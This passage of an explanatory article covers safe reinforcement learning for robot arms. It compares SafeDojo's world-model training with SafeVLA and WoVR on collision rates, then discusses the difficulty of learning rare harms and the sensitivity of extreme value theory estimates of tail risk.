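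For each starting scene, the policy makes 16 imagined attempts, and training favours those with more reward and less cost than the others. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, which emphasises its most dangerous moments. However, the constraint, a budget of 0.2 enforced by a Lagrange multiplier, still applies to the average cost over attempts.

The main test uses a simulated arm that moves objects around obstacles. At level I the obstacles are placed as in training, and at level II they are in new positions. The last two measures below are averages of the published results for the 16 tasks at each level.

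| Measure | Starting policy | SafeVLA's method | SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I: success without a collision | 39.0% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| Level I: episodes with a collision | 36.1% | 28.8% | 27.3% |
| Level I: steps in contact per episode | 18.2 | 16.1 | 10.6 |
| Level II: success without a collision | 43.4% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Level II: episodes with a collision | 29.4% | 24.1% | 26.3% |
| Level II: steps in contact per episode | 13.3 | 13.4 | 11.2 |

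At level I, SafeDojo outperformed SafeVLA's method mostly because it completed more tasks. The two had collisions in almost the same share of episodes, although SafeDojo's were shorter. At level II, SafeDojo collided slightly more often.

The results on physical robots are more impressive. In 50 trials over five tasks, SafeDojo succeeded 38 times and touched the obstacle in three of those successes. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but has no safety cost, succeeded 33 times and touched the obstacle in 22 of them. SafeVLA's method succeeded 20 times and touched it in two. SafeDojo used no recordings of unsafe behaviour by the real robot.

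For rare harm, the main weakness is that the world model has to learn what an accident looks like. Collecting 750 collisions is easy when the starting policy collides in a third of its episodes. If an injury happens in one episode in 10,000, recording 750 injuries takes about 7.5 million episodes, unless engineers stage them. A world model trained without examples of breaking glass may predict that a pushed glass slides harmlessly across the table, and the policy would then learn that pushing glasses is safe.

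The even split between episodes with and without collisions can also mislead. Suppose a contact detector catches 90% of harmful episodes and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless ones. If half of all episodes are harmful, nine alarms in ten are correct. If one in 10,000 is harmful, only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct, and a policy trained on those alarms would mostly learn to avoid safe things.

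A policy that meets the budget in imagination may not meet it in use. The policy that the developers selected had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget, but the robot still collided in more than a quarter of test episodes. According to the paper, the predicted cost doesn't establish that the robot satisfies the original constraint, prediction errors can build up over long episodes, and the collision labels don't record the force of contact.

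### Extrapolating beyond the worst episode so far

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of floods, offers a way to estimate the probability of costs higher than any in the data. For many distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow one family of curves:

$$P(C > u + x) \approx P(C > u)\left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

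$\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. An engineer fits both to moderately bad episodes, which are fairly common, and uses them to estimate the probability of much worse ones.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds this idea into training. Its method, EVO, models the extreme costs and constrains a very high quantile of cost instead of the average. The paper reports significantly fewer violations during training than the methods it compares against, with competitive task performance. It also proves that EVO is less likely to violate the constraint than expected-cost methods, and that its estimates vary less than those from quantile regression, which learns each quantile directly from the data.

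The extrapolation is very sensitive to $\xi$. Suppose 1% of 25,000 episodes have a cost above 50, the scale is 10, and the engineer wants to estimate the probability of a cost above 150.

| Tail weight $\xi$ | Probability of a cost above 150 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 102,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 |

With 250 episodes above the threshold, the typical error in $\xi$ is about 0.08. That is too large to reliably tell these three cases apart, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of ten. The policy also changes during training, so the 250 episodes come from many policies, each with its own tail.

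A more basic assumption is that the worst accidents are larger versions of the bad episodes already in the data. This is plausible for a robot that gets stuck and keeps bumping into a wall, since an episode with 150 bumps is a longer run of the same behavior as one with 60. The assumption fails for policy B, which has a cost of 0 until it injures someone and 1,000 when it does. If the robot has only bumped into furniture so far, the fitted curve can be used to estimate the chance of many more bumps, but not the chance that the robot will hand a child a pan of hot oil.
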